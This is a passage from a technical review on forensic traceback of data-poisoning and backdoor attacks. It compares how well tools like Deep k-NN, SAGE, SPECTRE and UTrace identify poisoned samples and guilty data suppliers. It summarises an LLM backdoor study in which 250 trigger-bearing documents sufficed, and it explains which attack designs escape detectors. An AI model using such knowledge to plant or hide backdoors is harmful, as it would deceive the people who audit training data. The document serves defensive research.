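In both tests, the network that supplied the feature space was trained only on clean data. An investigator of a Bullseye Polytope attack may also have such a network. In a Witches' Brew attack, the poison helps to shape the feature space that the filters use to detect it. Because that attack matches gradients, its poison also doesn't have to be near the target in feature space. If an altered ship image is still close to other ship images there, both filters will fail to flag it.

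### Is the adapted version no better than guessing?

Shan and colleagues ran both filters after Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew attacks and concluded that the filters performed about as well as random guessing. Readers can check this conclusion against the last column of the table, which gives the precision an investigator would get by flagging training images at random. That precision equals the injection rate, however many images the investigator flags.

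| Attack | Data | Deep k-NN: precision | Deep k-NN: recall | L2-norm: precision | L2-norm: recall | Random flagging: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 36.1% | 74.3% | 34.5% | 78.0% | 0.01% |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 57.9% | 79.6% | 53.4% | 72.4% | 0.01% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 53.9% | 52.1% | 42.8% | 1% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 53.5% | 47.2% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 1% |

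Taken at face value, the results are far better than chance. In the first row, five of the 50,000 images are poisoned. Deep k-NN found three or four of them on average (74.3% recall) and flagged only about ten images in total (36.1% precision). Ten images picked at random would include a poisoned one about once in a thousand tries. Even random picks from the attacker's class alone would have a precision of only 0.1%.

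Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN would have flagged about 550 images, of which 270 were poisoned. Its precision of about 49% is roughly five times the 10% expected from picking images at random from the attacker's class.

The results for Witches' Brew on ImageNet are harder to judge because, as with the ImageNet backdoors, the attacker's class may have been mostly poison (about 91% here). If so, flagging the whole class would have beaten both filters.

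They may have compared the results to guessing because the Witches' Brew figures are all fairly close to 50%, which is what coin tosses would give on a sample that was half poison and half clean. If they did measure precision on such a sample, the comparison is right for Witches' Brew, and precision on the full training set would be only about 1%. Their description of the experiment doesn't mention a balanced sample, and it doesn't give k or ε.

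The norm filter must differ from the original version in some way. If the classes are equal in size and all the poison is in one of them, the original's precision cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10 or 0.1% on ImageNet. Restricting the filter to the attacker's class, or using a single cutoff across all classes instead of one per class, would remove this limit.

### Stopping an attack while missing most of its poison

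In a newer experiment, Han, Atefi and colleagues (*SAGE*, 2026) reported both the number of images removed and the share of attacks stopped. They attacked CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images at a time and ran several defences, including Deep k-NN with k equal to the class size. They then retrained the model on the remaining data and tried the attack again. Each row of the table averages 20 attacks, and the perturbation budget is on a scale of 0 to 255. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

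| Attack | Budget | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Deep k-NN | Poisoned images found (of 500) | Clean images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 100% | 20% | 64.5 | 187 | 26% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 100% | 0% | 175.6 | 188 | 48% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 95% | 10% | 219.2 | 187 | 54% |
| Witches' Brew | 8 | 75% | 10% | 19.0 | 186 | 9% |
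| Witches' Brew | 16 | 95% | 10% | 39.0 | 186 | 17% |
| Witches' Brew | 22 | 100% | 5% | 56.4 | 186 | 23% |

The second row is the clearest example. Deep k-NN stopped all 20 attacks, which is excellent for a defence. But about half of the 363 images it removed were clean, and about 324 of the 500 poisoned images stayed in the training set, so an investigator relying on it would have missed about two-thirds of the evidence.

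The geometry of Bullseye Polytope probably explains why removing so few images can stop it. Deep k-NN flags the altered ships that have moved far enough in feature space to have mostly frogs as neighbours, and these are also the ones that pull the target frog towards the label "ship". The altered ships that it misses are still among other ships, where they do little harm. This would also explain why Deep k-NN finds more poison at larger budgets, which let the attacker move each image further.

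Against Witches' Brew at a budget of 8, the filter removed only 19 of 500 poisoned images, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10%. The removals may not be the only reason. The retrained models were about 90% accurate on clean test images, compared with 95% for the undefended ones, and losing 0.4% of the training data cannot explain a five-point drop. All the defences in this part of the comparison showed accuracy drops of about four to seven points. Something else about the training may have changed, which could also have weakened the attack.

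To separate the two effects, Han and colleagues would have had to retrain on the full poisoned dataset, or on a dataset missing 205 random images, but they report doing neither. Peri and colleagues did include a random control, in which removing 10% of the fine-tuning images stopped a third of the Convex Polytope attacks. There were also only 20 trials, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all 20 about 5% of the time.

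Other defences show an even wider gap between stopping an attack and finding its data. EPIC, which drops images whose gradients look isolated from the rest, cut the success of Witches' Brew from 95% to 5% at a budget of 16. It removed about 20,000 images, or 40% of the training set, but only about 60 of them were poisoned, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 200. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs, stopped 98.6% of the Convex Polytope attacks in the original Deep k-NN tests without flagging any images.

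An investigator therefore cannot measure a defence's recall or precision by its effect on attack success. If an attack fails after retraining, this is some evidence that the removed images include a few of the important ones, provided that the attack still works when the same number of images is removed at random.

### Why the two sets of recall figures differ

With a budget of 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255), Shan and colleagues measured 74% recall for Deep k-NN against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10. In the newer experiment, recall was 13%. Against Witches' Brew, recall was 54% in Shan and colleagues' experiment and 4% in the newer one.

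The amount of poison could explain part of the difference for Bullseye Polytope. An attack with five poisoned images needs nearly all of them to move close to the frog, but one with 500 can succeed even if many don't move far, and Deep k-NN will not detect those. The amount of poison can't explain the difference for Witches' Brew, because both experiments used 500 poisoned images.

Selection is another possible cause, since Shan and colleagues traced only successful attacks, whereas a quarter of the Witches' Brew attacks at a budget of 8 in the newer experiment failed. But even if Deep k-NN found no poisoned images in the failed attacks, it would have found only about 25 of the 500 in the successful ones, a recall of 5%.

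The most likely cause is that the two teams set up the filter differently. In the newer experiment, Deep k-NN removed 186 to 188 clean images at every budget for both attacks. These are probably much the same images each time, such as photos that are hard for a network to classify. In the 2022 test on Bullseye Polytope, it flagged only about seven clean images from a dataset of the same size. Shan and colleagues may have restricted the filter to the attacker's class, used a different k or ranked the images differently. The networks also differed, with a WideResNet in 2022 and a ResNet-18 in 2026.

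Searching only the attacker's class would again raise precision but leave recall as low as before. If the 187 or so clean images were spread evenly over the ten classes, about 19 would be in that class. Precision in the newer experiment would then rise from 26–54% to 78–92% for Bullseye Polytope, and from 9–23% to 50–75% for Witches' Brew. The actual gain would depend on the class, since networks presumably confuse cats with dogs more often than ships with frogs.

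### Starting from two confirmed poisoned images

Han and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own tool, SAGE, which starts from a few images already verified as clean or poisoned. Their standard set of 22 contains 20 clean images, two from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. The poisoned images give SAGE examples of this particular attack, which a general search for outliers lacks.

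A set of 22 images is too small to train a classifier on, so SAGE compares images instead. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of images in 100 classes that contains none of the attacker's poison. During training, the network predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to others, so it learns to put similar images close together.

To judge a suspect image i, SAGE calculates a weighted average over the verified images j:

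score(i) = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two images in feature space, and g is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The number τ, which the network learns during training, sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE flags the image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, and a suspect ship has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned images, 0.6 to the two clean ships and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. The weights are about 32,900 for each poisoned image, 2,440 for each clean ship and 13 for each of the rest. The score is 0.93, so SAGE flags the ship. If its similarity were 0.7 to the poisoned images and 0.75 to the clean ships, the score would be 0.34 and SAGE would not flag it.

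Han and colleagues report a τ of 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another for what seems to be the same configuration. Anyone who rebuilds the tool should check this setting, because with 3.5 the first ship would score about 0.39 and pass.

SAGE found nearly all the poison in the CIFAR-10 tests:

| Attack | Recall | Precision | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 98–99% | 49–65% | 0% |
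| Bullseye Polytope | 99–100% | 58–60% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | 96–99% | 54–60% | 0–5% |

The ranges cover the three budgets. Recall is much higher than with Deep k-NN, especially for Witches' Brew. Precision is only moderate, because SAGE also flagged about 270 to 510 clean images each time. Knowing the attacker's label may help less here than with Deep k-NN, because the poisoned images are slightly altered ships and the clean images that resemble them are probably also ships.

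These figures would not hold for an attack with very little poison. If SAGE flagged 350 clean images while searching for five poisoned ones, its precision would be about 1%, and the investigator would need to have found two of the five already.

Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, possibly because features learned from CIFAR-100 suit CIFAR-10 better than Tiny ImageNet. Against Bullseye Polytope, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images at 67% precision, while Deep k-NN found 78 at 35% precision. Han and colleagues, who also tested SAGE on clean-label backdoors, warn that it may do worse on data unlike ordinary photos, such as medical images. They also expect problems if an attacker makes the poisoned images less alike, but they have not tested this.

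SAGE's results also depend on how the clean images are chosen. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. It also needed about five verified poisoned images, rather than two, to find most of the poison.

An investigator who needs two confirmed poisoned images is unlikely to find them just by looking at photos. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of this kind of poison. A better check might be to find the original of a suspect photo and compare the pixels, since the attacker usually starts from an ordinary picture.

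Deep k-NN could provide suspect images for an investigator to check, and the confirmed poisons could then serve as examples for SAGE. At a budget of 16, about half of the images that Deep k-NN flagged in the Bullseye Polytope attacks were poisoned, so an investigator would have to check about four to find two. For Witches' Brew at a budget of 8, they would have to check about 22, no better than checking random images from the attacker's class. Restricting the list to that class might reduce this to four. Nobody has tested the two tools together, but they could complement each other, since Deep k-NN misses most of the poison but needs no verified examples, and SAGE finds most of it once it has a couple.

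### Starting from the misclassified image

In a Bullseye Polytope attack, the investigator already has one useful reference point, because the poisoned images surround the image that the model misclassified. Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, propose a traceback tool that uses this fact:

1. Take the training images that carry the wrong label, "ship".
2. Keep the k images that lie nearest to the misclassified frog in feature space.
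3. Split them into two clusters with k-means.
4. Flag the cluster whose centre is nearer to the frog.

In the one-dimensional example, the frog is at 2.1. If the tool keeps all seven images labelled "ship", the two clusters are the poisoned ships, centred at 2.1, and the clean ships, centred at 12. The tool flags the poisoned cluster and makes no mistakes. Unlike the other two distance filters, the tool uses both the captured input and its label.

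Abomakhleb and colleagues report a precision of 99% and a recall of 95% against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, with k = 25. This would be a large improvement on Deep k-NN, but the paper is too inconsistent for an investigator to rely on. Its formula flags the nearer cluster, as in step 4, while its pseudocode flags the farther one. In the example, the pseudocode would flag all five clean ships and miss both poisoned ones.

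The recall is also hard to reconcile with the amount of poison. The tool keeps 25 images, so it can flag at most 25. Abomakhleb and colleagues say they poisoned 10% or 20% of the data. Even if that means 10% of one class, it comes to 500 images, so recall could not exceed 5%. The paper also gives two recall figures for the same setting, 95% in the abstract and at least 99% in the results.

The reported accuracy suggests that something went wrong with the attack. The poisoned model classified only 36.7% of clean test images correctly, and removing the poison raised this to 98.2%. An attack on a single image should not lower overall accuracy this much. Under the same attack, the CIFAR-10 models of Shan and colleagues were still 93% accurate, and those of Han and colleagues about 95%. The tests covered one attack on one dataset, and the comparison with Deep k-NN used a precision of about 20%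 from earlier work rather than a new run.

The idea behind the tool is still reasonable for Bullseye Polytope, though probably not for Witches' Brew, whose poison can lie far from the target. The attacks used to test SAGE would be a good way to test it. SAGE needs two confirmed poisoned images, which are its hardest input to obtain. Ranking the images in the attacker's class by their distance from the captured misclassified image would show whether that image can replace them.

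## What makes an attack hard to trace

Shan and colleagues conclude that some adapted defences succeed against simple attacks but all fail against "stronger" ones. "Stronger" could mean that an attack succeeds more often, needs fewer poisoned samples, changes each sample less, uses a less regular trigger, or leaves its poisoned samples mixed in with clean data in feature space. An attack can have some of these properties without the others, and some make it easier to trace.

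An attack with a high success rate can still be easy to trace. The Trojan attack worked more than 99% of the time, and both adapted backdoor defences traced it well. Traceability also depends on more than the amount of poison. BadNets and the physical backdoor both had a 10% injection rate, but Neural Cleanse found nearly all the poison in one case and none in the other.

### Attacks that work better but hide less

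Larger changes to each image usually make an attack more reliable, but they also move the poisoned images further from where they would normally lie. The table shows this for two triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10. The feature collision figures come from Han and colleagues' tests of Deep k-NN, and the Bullseye Polytope figures come from Shan and colleagues' tests of their purpose-built tool. Budgets are on a scale of 0 to 255.

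| Attack | Tool | Perturbation budget | Attack success without a defence | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 8 | 15% | 7% |
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 16 | 25% | 17% |
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 22 | 35% | 23% |
| Bullseye Polytope | purpose-built traceback | 3 | 29% | 95% |
| Bullseye Polytope | purpose-built traceback | 8 | 86% | 97% |
| Bullseye Polytope | purpose-built traceback | 13 | 94% | 99% |
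| Bullseye Polytope | purpose-built traceback | 23 | 98% | 99% |

Using fewer poisoned samples makes an attack somewhat harder to trace, but also less effective. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested a backdoor called Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. With 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack worked 89% of the time, and the defence SPECTRE found 96% of the poisoned images. With 50, the attack worked 70% of the time, and SPECTRE still found 84% of them, or about 42 images.

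### How little poison an attack needs

An attack on a language model can succeed even when poisoned documents make up a very small share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack used poisoned documents to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

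When the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, a tool that wrongly flags a fixed share of clean data becomes much less precise as the training set grows. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, the two training sets hold roughly 7 million and 155 million documents. A tool that finds all the poison and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would have a precision of 3.4% on the smaller set and 0.16% on the larger.

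Poisoned documents can be easy to find even when they are rare, if they share a trigger. Every poisoned document in these experiments contains the same trigger phrase, so an investigator who knows the phrase could find all 250 with a text search. Souly and colleagues studied the attack rather than how to detect it, and all the tests of the adapted tools used higher injection rates.

Does the attacker have to make up for rarer poison with a more visible trigger? Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, answer this for a very simple model, a single artificial neuron that separates two overlapping clouds of data. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker poisons, and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves a sample. To keep the same attack success rate as π shrinks, the attacker needs

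α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the model's features are fixed

α ∝ π^(−1/4) if the model learns its features from the data

With 100 times less poison, the trigger has to be ten times stronger if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times stronger if the model learns its features, because it can then develop one that responds to the trigger itself. Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on synthetic data and three small image collections, and the networks that learned their features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate.

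The distance that guarantees success for spectral signatures is inversely proportional to the square root of the poisoned share, so it rises tenfold when the poison becomes 100 times rarer. It therefore grows faster than the trigger strength α that the attacker needs. This comparison is only suggestive, because α measures a change to the input, while the guarantee concerns distances in feature space, where a network may amplify the trigger. The theory also doesn't fully account for the language-model results. Under the theory, 20 times as much clean data would require a trigger about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues kept the trigger unchanged.

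### Activation clustering and the assumption of separate clusters

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that every backdoor defence needs some assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and several other tools assume latent separability, meaning that in feature space the attacker's target class splits into a clean group and a poisoned group, while every other class forms a single group.

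Activation clustering applies this assumption most directly. Like spectral signatures, it examines a trained network's activations one label at a time. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compress each sample's activations into a few numbers and split each class into two clusters with k-means. They then have to decide whether either cluster is poisoned, because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues offer three tests. One looks at size, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas poison formed a smaller cluster of its own. Another measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most informative test trains a new model without the suspect cluster and asks it to label the removed samples:

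score = (samples given their original label) / (samples given the most common other label)

Suppose the suspect cluster contains 500 images labelled "ship", and the new model labels 40 of them "ship" and 430 "frog". The score is 0.09, far below the suggested threshold of 1, so the cluster is probably poisoned. If the input that revealed the attack was also a frog, the cluster matches the observed attack and isn't just an irregularity in the data. The test can't work for clean-label poison, because the new model would still label a correctly labelled ship "ship".

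In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means separated the poison from the clean data more than 99% of the time. But the size test can fail badly if most of a class is poisoned. In the BadNets attack on ImageNet that Shan and colleagues used, the smaller cluster would probably be the 1,300 or so genuine images.

### Attacks that mix poison with clean data

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) investigated why the two clusters appear. They trained traffic-sign models with ordinary backdoors and pasted the trigger onto pictures that belonged to no class. The models gave at least 98.7% of these pictures the attacker's label. The trigger alone was therefore enough to produce that label, and it largely determined where an image lay in feature space.

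The trigger in the TaCT attack works only on images from certain source classes, because the training data also includes "cover" images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model therefore has to consider the rest of the image as well as the trigger, which brings the poisoned images closer to clean ones in feature space.

Neural Cleanse was almost useless against the attack that Tang and colleagues tested. They built 1,376 poisoned traffic-sign models, each with one target label among 43. The tool flagged 6.5% of the target labels and 5.4% of the innocent ones. Activation clustering could not cleanly distinguish the poisoned class from the others either.

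Some tools remain unreliable even when the defender knows the source class. Tang and colleagues gave that information to STRIP, which screens live inputs by blending them with other images. It helped, but when STRIP caught 95% of the triggered traffic signs, it still wrongly flagged 54% of the clean ones.

The poison in TaCT may be less hidden than these results suggest. Tang and colleagues could trace it with their own tool, SCAn, which describes each sample's position in feature space as

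position = identity of the class + variation

SCAn uses a small set of clean samples to learn how images normally vary within a class, for example in lighting and pose. This variation should look much the same in every class. SCAn then tests whether one identity or two better explains each class. Qi and colleagues found that TaCT's poisoned samples stayed visibly separate from clean data when they trained the network with standard data augmentation (small random changes to the training images).

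They therefore designed two attacks that use cover images and vary the trigger from one sample to the next. The table shows how much of the poison four detectors found when each attack placed 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Attack success | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
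| Blend | 89% | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 63% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive Blend | 76.5% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive Patch | 97.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks in the last two rows are hard to trace, which is what matters most to an investigator. Adaptive Blend succeeds less often than any other attack in the table, but it is much harder to trace than BadNets. Spectral signatures did slightly better than chance against the attacks in those two rows, but that is little help, because its published rule flags 225 images in the target class, of which only 15 to 20 would be poisoned.

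Hiding the poison can weaken the attack. As Qi and colleagues added cover images to Adaptive Blend, the share of poison that SPECTRE found fell from 67% to zero, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 89% to 57%. When they used about 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150, Adaptive Blend and a second attack they tested both became much easier to detect.

Cover images also complicate the investigation. They count as poisoned samples because the attacker inserted them, but they don't carry the label that the model gave by mistake. An investigator who searches only the images with that label will miss them, along with any supplier who contributed only cover images. The detection rates in the table also exclude cover images, because the rates cover only mislabelled images.

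Even these attacks don't make poisoned and clean samples identical. Knowing which samples were poisoned, Qi and colleagues fitted the linear boundary that best separates the two groups and still found a difference between them. A detector that starts without known examples can't easily find that boundary. An investigator who has already confirmed some poisoned images might, as with SAGE, though Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on these attacks.

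### Physical objects and malware features

The physical backdoor needs no special design to hide its poison. Wenger and colleagues compared the network's activations on photos with and without the trigger object and found correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. Their explanation is that sunglasses and bandanas are real objects that the network's feature space may already represent, unlike a computer-generated square. The trigger also varies with the pose and lighting of each photo, so Neural Cleanse has no fixed pattern to reconstruct.

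| Trigger | Models in which Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor | Poison found by spectral signatures | Poison found by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 60% | 44% | 43% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% |
| Outline tattoo | 0% | 43% | 54% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 0% | 44% | 48% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% |

Activation clustering also wrongly flagged 58–74% of the clean photos, so a clean photo was more likely to be flagged than a poisoned one. The high injection rate in these tests, 25%, may partly explain this. It implies about 143 poisoned photos in a class with some 43 clean ones, so a rule that flags the smaller cluster would flag the clean ones. Wenger and colleagues also retrained only the last two layers of the networks, so most of the features had been learned from other face photos. That probably made it harder for the networks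 to develop a separate response to the trigger.

Attackers can sometimes use edited photos instead of real ones. Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto ordinary portraits, and people wearing the real objects could then set off the backdoor. These edited photos are probably more regular, and so easier to trace, but Wenger and colleagues ran the four defences only on models trained with real photos.

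The malware trigger covers about 5% of a program's features. Its size alone can't explain why Neural Cleanse failed, because the tool traced the Trojan attack well with a patch that covered about 7% of each image. The labels are a more likely reason. When a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", only the trigger supports that label, so the network has to respond to it strongly. A harmless program labelled "harmless" already fits its label, so the network can learn the label without relying much on the trigger.

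The trigger can also look natural. Shan and colleagues describe the trigger's 128 features as the most important ones for recognising harmless software, so a program with the trigger may look like a typical harmless one. Severi and colleagues found the attack especially hard to defend against when the poisoned files blend in with legitimate ones. In that case, the poison may not create the unusual direction in feature space that spectral signatures rely on.

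### Clean-label backdoors in the SAGE experiment

Correct labels can also make a backdoor in images harder to trace. Besides the triggerless attacks, Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images, a tenth of the target class. Narcissus computes a trigger that pushes images strongly towards that class. The three Wicked attacks use existing kinds of trigger but choose carefully which images to poison. The table gives the attack success rate after Han and colleagues removed the images each defence flagged and retrained the model.

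| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering's results ranged from the best in the table to no effect, even though all four attacks used the same number of poisoned images and had similar success rates without a defence. The Wicked-BadNets result is the most surprising, because activation clustering found all the poison in the ordinary BadNets attack that Qi and colleagues tested. Correct labels and a careful choice of images seem to have hidden a kind of trigger that is otherwise easy to detect.

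Han and colleagues don't report how many poisoned images each tool found in these four attacks, but the accuracy of the retrained models roughly indicates what the tools removed. After activation clustering, accuracy fell from 95% to 90% for Narcissus, which suggests that the tool also discarded a lot of clean data. Accuracy barely changed for the Wicked attacks, so the tool probably flagged very little. SPECTRE always removes the samples at the top of its ranking, so its list for Wicked-BadNets was probably long enough but made up mostly of clean images.

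A fifth tool, FLARE, which looks for abnormal activations in all hidden layers, cut the success rate of the Wicked attacks to 7–10%. But it removed so much of the training data that the retrained models were only 46–55% accurate, and an investigator could do very little with such a long list of flagged examples.

### Tested and untested combinations

Researchers have tested these tools unevenly. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of backdoor defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on ImageNet, and that most tests used simple, visible patches. The table below summarises the results for the adapted tools and closely related ones. "Mixed" means a tool found much of the poison, or largely stopped the attack, in some tests but not in others. A dash means the studies report no test.

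| Property of the attack | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Activation clustering | Neural Cleanse | Deep k-NN and norm filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, wrong labels | finds most | finds most | finds most | finds most | – |
| The same, with under 0.5% of the data poisoned | mixed | usually finds most | finds most | – | – |
| Faint pattern across the whole image | mixed | finds most | finds none | mostly fails | – |
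| Trigger works only on some classes | mixed | mixed | mostly fails | near chance | – |
| Physical object as trigger | mixed, many false flags | – | fails | mostly fails | – |
| Backdoor with correct labels | mixed | mixed | mixed | fails on malware, otherwise – | – |
| No trigger | – | – | – | no trigger to find | mixed |
| Designed to blend in feature space | finds 10–13% | finds 0–7% | finds none | – | – |
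| A few hundred documents in a language model's training data | – | – | – | – | – |

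## How accurate a tool must be to assign blame

The precision an investigator needs depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong flag does little harm in data cleaning, but in an investigation it can lead to a false accusation, which *UTrace* warns can have legal consequences for innocent people.

A simple rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a wrong flag is c times as costly as a missed poisoned sample. Acting on a flag is then worthwhile only if

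probability that the sample is poisoned > c / (c + 1)

If leaving a poisoned image in the data is ten times as bad as losing a clean one, the precision threshold is 9%, so a precision of 43% is more than enough for cleaning. If accusing an innocent supplier is 99 times as bad as missing a guilty one, the threshold is 99%. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, only the event-based tool of Shan and colleagues reaches that threshold. Against Bullseye Polytope on the same data, its precision is 98.4%, just below the required 99%.

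### From percentages to counts

Precision and recall do not show how many innocent samples are on the list. The counts below are calculated from the percentages given earlier for spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and the event-based tool.

| Attack | Tool | Precision | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | event-based | 99.5% | 4,945 | 25 |
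| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 98.7% | 4,830 | 64 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | spectral signatures | 95.3% | 4,620 | 228 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | event-based | 99.1% | about 127,000 | about 1,150 |
| Physical backdoor | spectral signatures | 43.2% | 51 | 67 |
| Malware backdoor | spectral signatures | 2.1% | about 900 | about 42,000 |

On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures and the event-based tool are about four percentage points apart, but spectral signatures flags nine times as many clean images. Even a tool with high precision can wrongly flag many images when the attack is large, as the ImageNet row shows. If every ImageNet picture came from a different website, the event-based tool would point to about 1,150 innocent sites.

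### When a verdict about a supplier survives

Usually, though, one supplier provides many samples, and an investigator can compare the total number of flags for each supplier. Suppose ten suppliers each provide 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Two of them are guilty, and each poisoned half of its images. The table shows how many flags each supplier would get from a tool as accurate as spectral signatures was against BadNets, and from one as accurate as it was against the physical backdoor.

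| Accuracy of the tool | False positives | Each guilty supplier | Each innocent supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.3% precision, 92.4% recall | spread evenly | 2,323 | 25 |
| 43.2% precision, 67.4% recall | spread evenly | 1,931 | 492 |
| 43.2% precision, 67.4% recall | half from one innocent supplier | 1,808 | 2,462 for that supplier, 246 for the others |

In the second row, most of the flagged images are clean, yet the guilty suppliers still stand out. In the third row, an innocent supplier ranks first. This could easily happen if that supplier took all its photos at night and the tool wrongly flagged them as poisoned. The more accurate tool avoids this error, because even if all 228 of its false positives came from one supplier, that supplier would still fall far below the guilty ones.

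The investigator also has to allow for how many images each supplier provided. At the error rate in the second row, an innocent supplier of 20,000 images would get about 1,970 flags, slightly more than a guilty supplier of 5,000. But the tool would flag only 10% of the innocent supplier's images, compared with 39% of the guilty supplier's.

None of this helps much when there is very little poison. Against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, the adapted Deep k-NN flagged on average about four of the five poisoned images and seven clean ones. If one of ten suppliers sent all five poisoned images, it would typically have four or five flags. But if the false positives fell at random, at least one innocent supplier would have three or more flags in nearly a quarter of investigations. If five suppliers sent one poisoned image each, guilty suppliers would average 1.4 flags each and innocent ones 0.7,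 a difference too small to justify blaming any of them.

### Scoring data owners directly

UTrace, a tool by Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, ranks data owners instead of samples. It is designed for joint training, where several owners, such as hospitals, split their data into encrypted shares so that servers can train a model without seeing anyone's records. Publishing a list of suspect samples would expose those records, so the tool reports only which owners look responsible.

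UTrace starts from the misclassified input and gives every training sample a GAS score, using the gradient comparison of Hammoudeh and Lowd. It then averages the k highest scores in each owner's dataset:

owner's score = (1/k) · (sum of the owner's k highest GAS scores)

For CIFAR-10, k is 32. Averaging over all of an owner's samples would dilute the evidence. If 50 of an owner's 5,000 images are poisoned and score 0.8, while the clean ones average zero, the overall average is only 0.008, but the average of the 32 highest scores is 0.8.

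The tool accuses an owner whose score is above a threshold. To set it, Rose and colleagues trained models on clean data, scored the owners for these models' ordinary mistakes, and chose a threshold that an innocent owner would exceed only 0.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to set the threshold because it directly limits false accusations and does not require knowing how much poison there is.

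The table compares UTrace with a method that unlearns one owner's data at a time and checks whether the mistake goes away. Between one and four of the ten owners were malicious, and the table gives the share of them that each method flagged.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | One malicious owner: UTrace | One: unlearning | Four malicious owners: UTrace | Four: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
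| BadNets | 5% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Subpopulation (mislabels one small group of similar images) | 2% | 72% | 92% | 24% | 2% |
| Witches' Brew | 1% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 1% | 35% | 79% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Malware backdoor | 1% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Unlearning looks slightly better against BadNets, but with one malicious owner it also wrongly flagged 2.5% of innocent owners. With nine innocent owners, that is about one false accusation in every four or five investigations, compared with about one in 500 for UTrace.

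At a 1% poisoning rate, the results range from almost perfect to useless, so the small amount of poison does not explain the tool's failures. The tool does worst on two attacks that use correctly labelled images with very small changes.

In the Witches' Brew tests, UTrace always ranked a malicious owner first, even when there were four malicious owners and it flagged no owner as malicious. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide whose data to examine first, but not to accuse anyone. The evidence is also limited, since the published percentages imply only 24 attacks.

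Two features of the tests probably make UTrace look more accurate than it is. The owners had almost the same mix of classes, so no innocent owner had an unusual collection like the night-time photos in the example above. The results also depend heavily on the value of k. With four malicious owners, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the share of BadNets owners accused from nearly 100% to under 40%, but the subpopulation attack was easiest to trace at 256. An investigator who doesn't know the type of attack can't tell which value to use.

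### Poison spread over several owners

Unlearning does so badly when several owners are malicious because they can hold the same poison. If two owners do, removing either one's data leaves the other's copy, so the backdoor survives and both owners look innocent.

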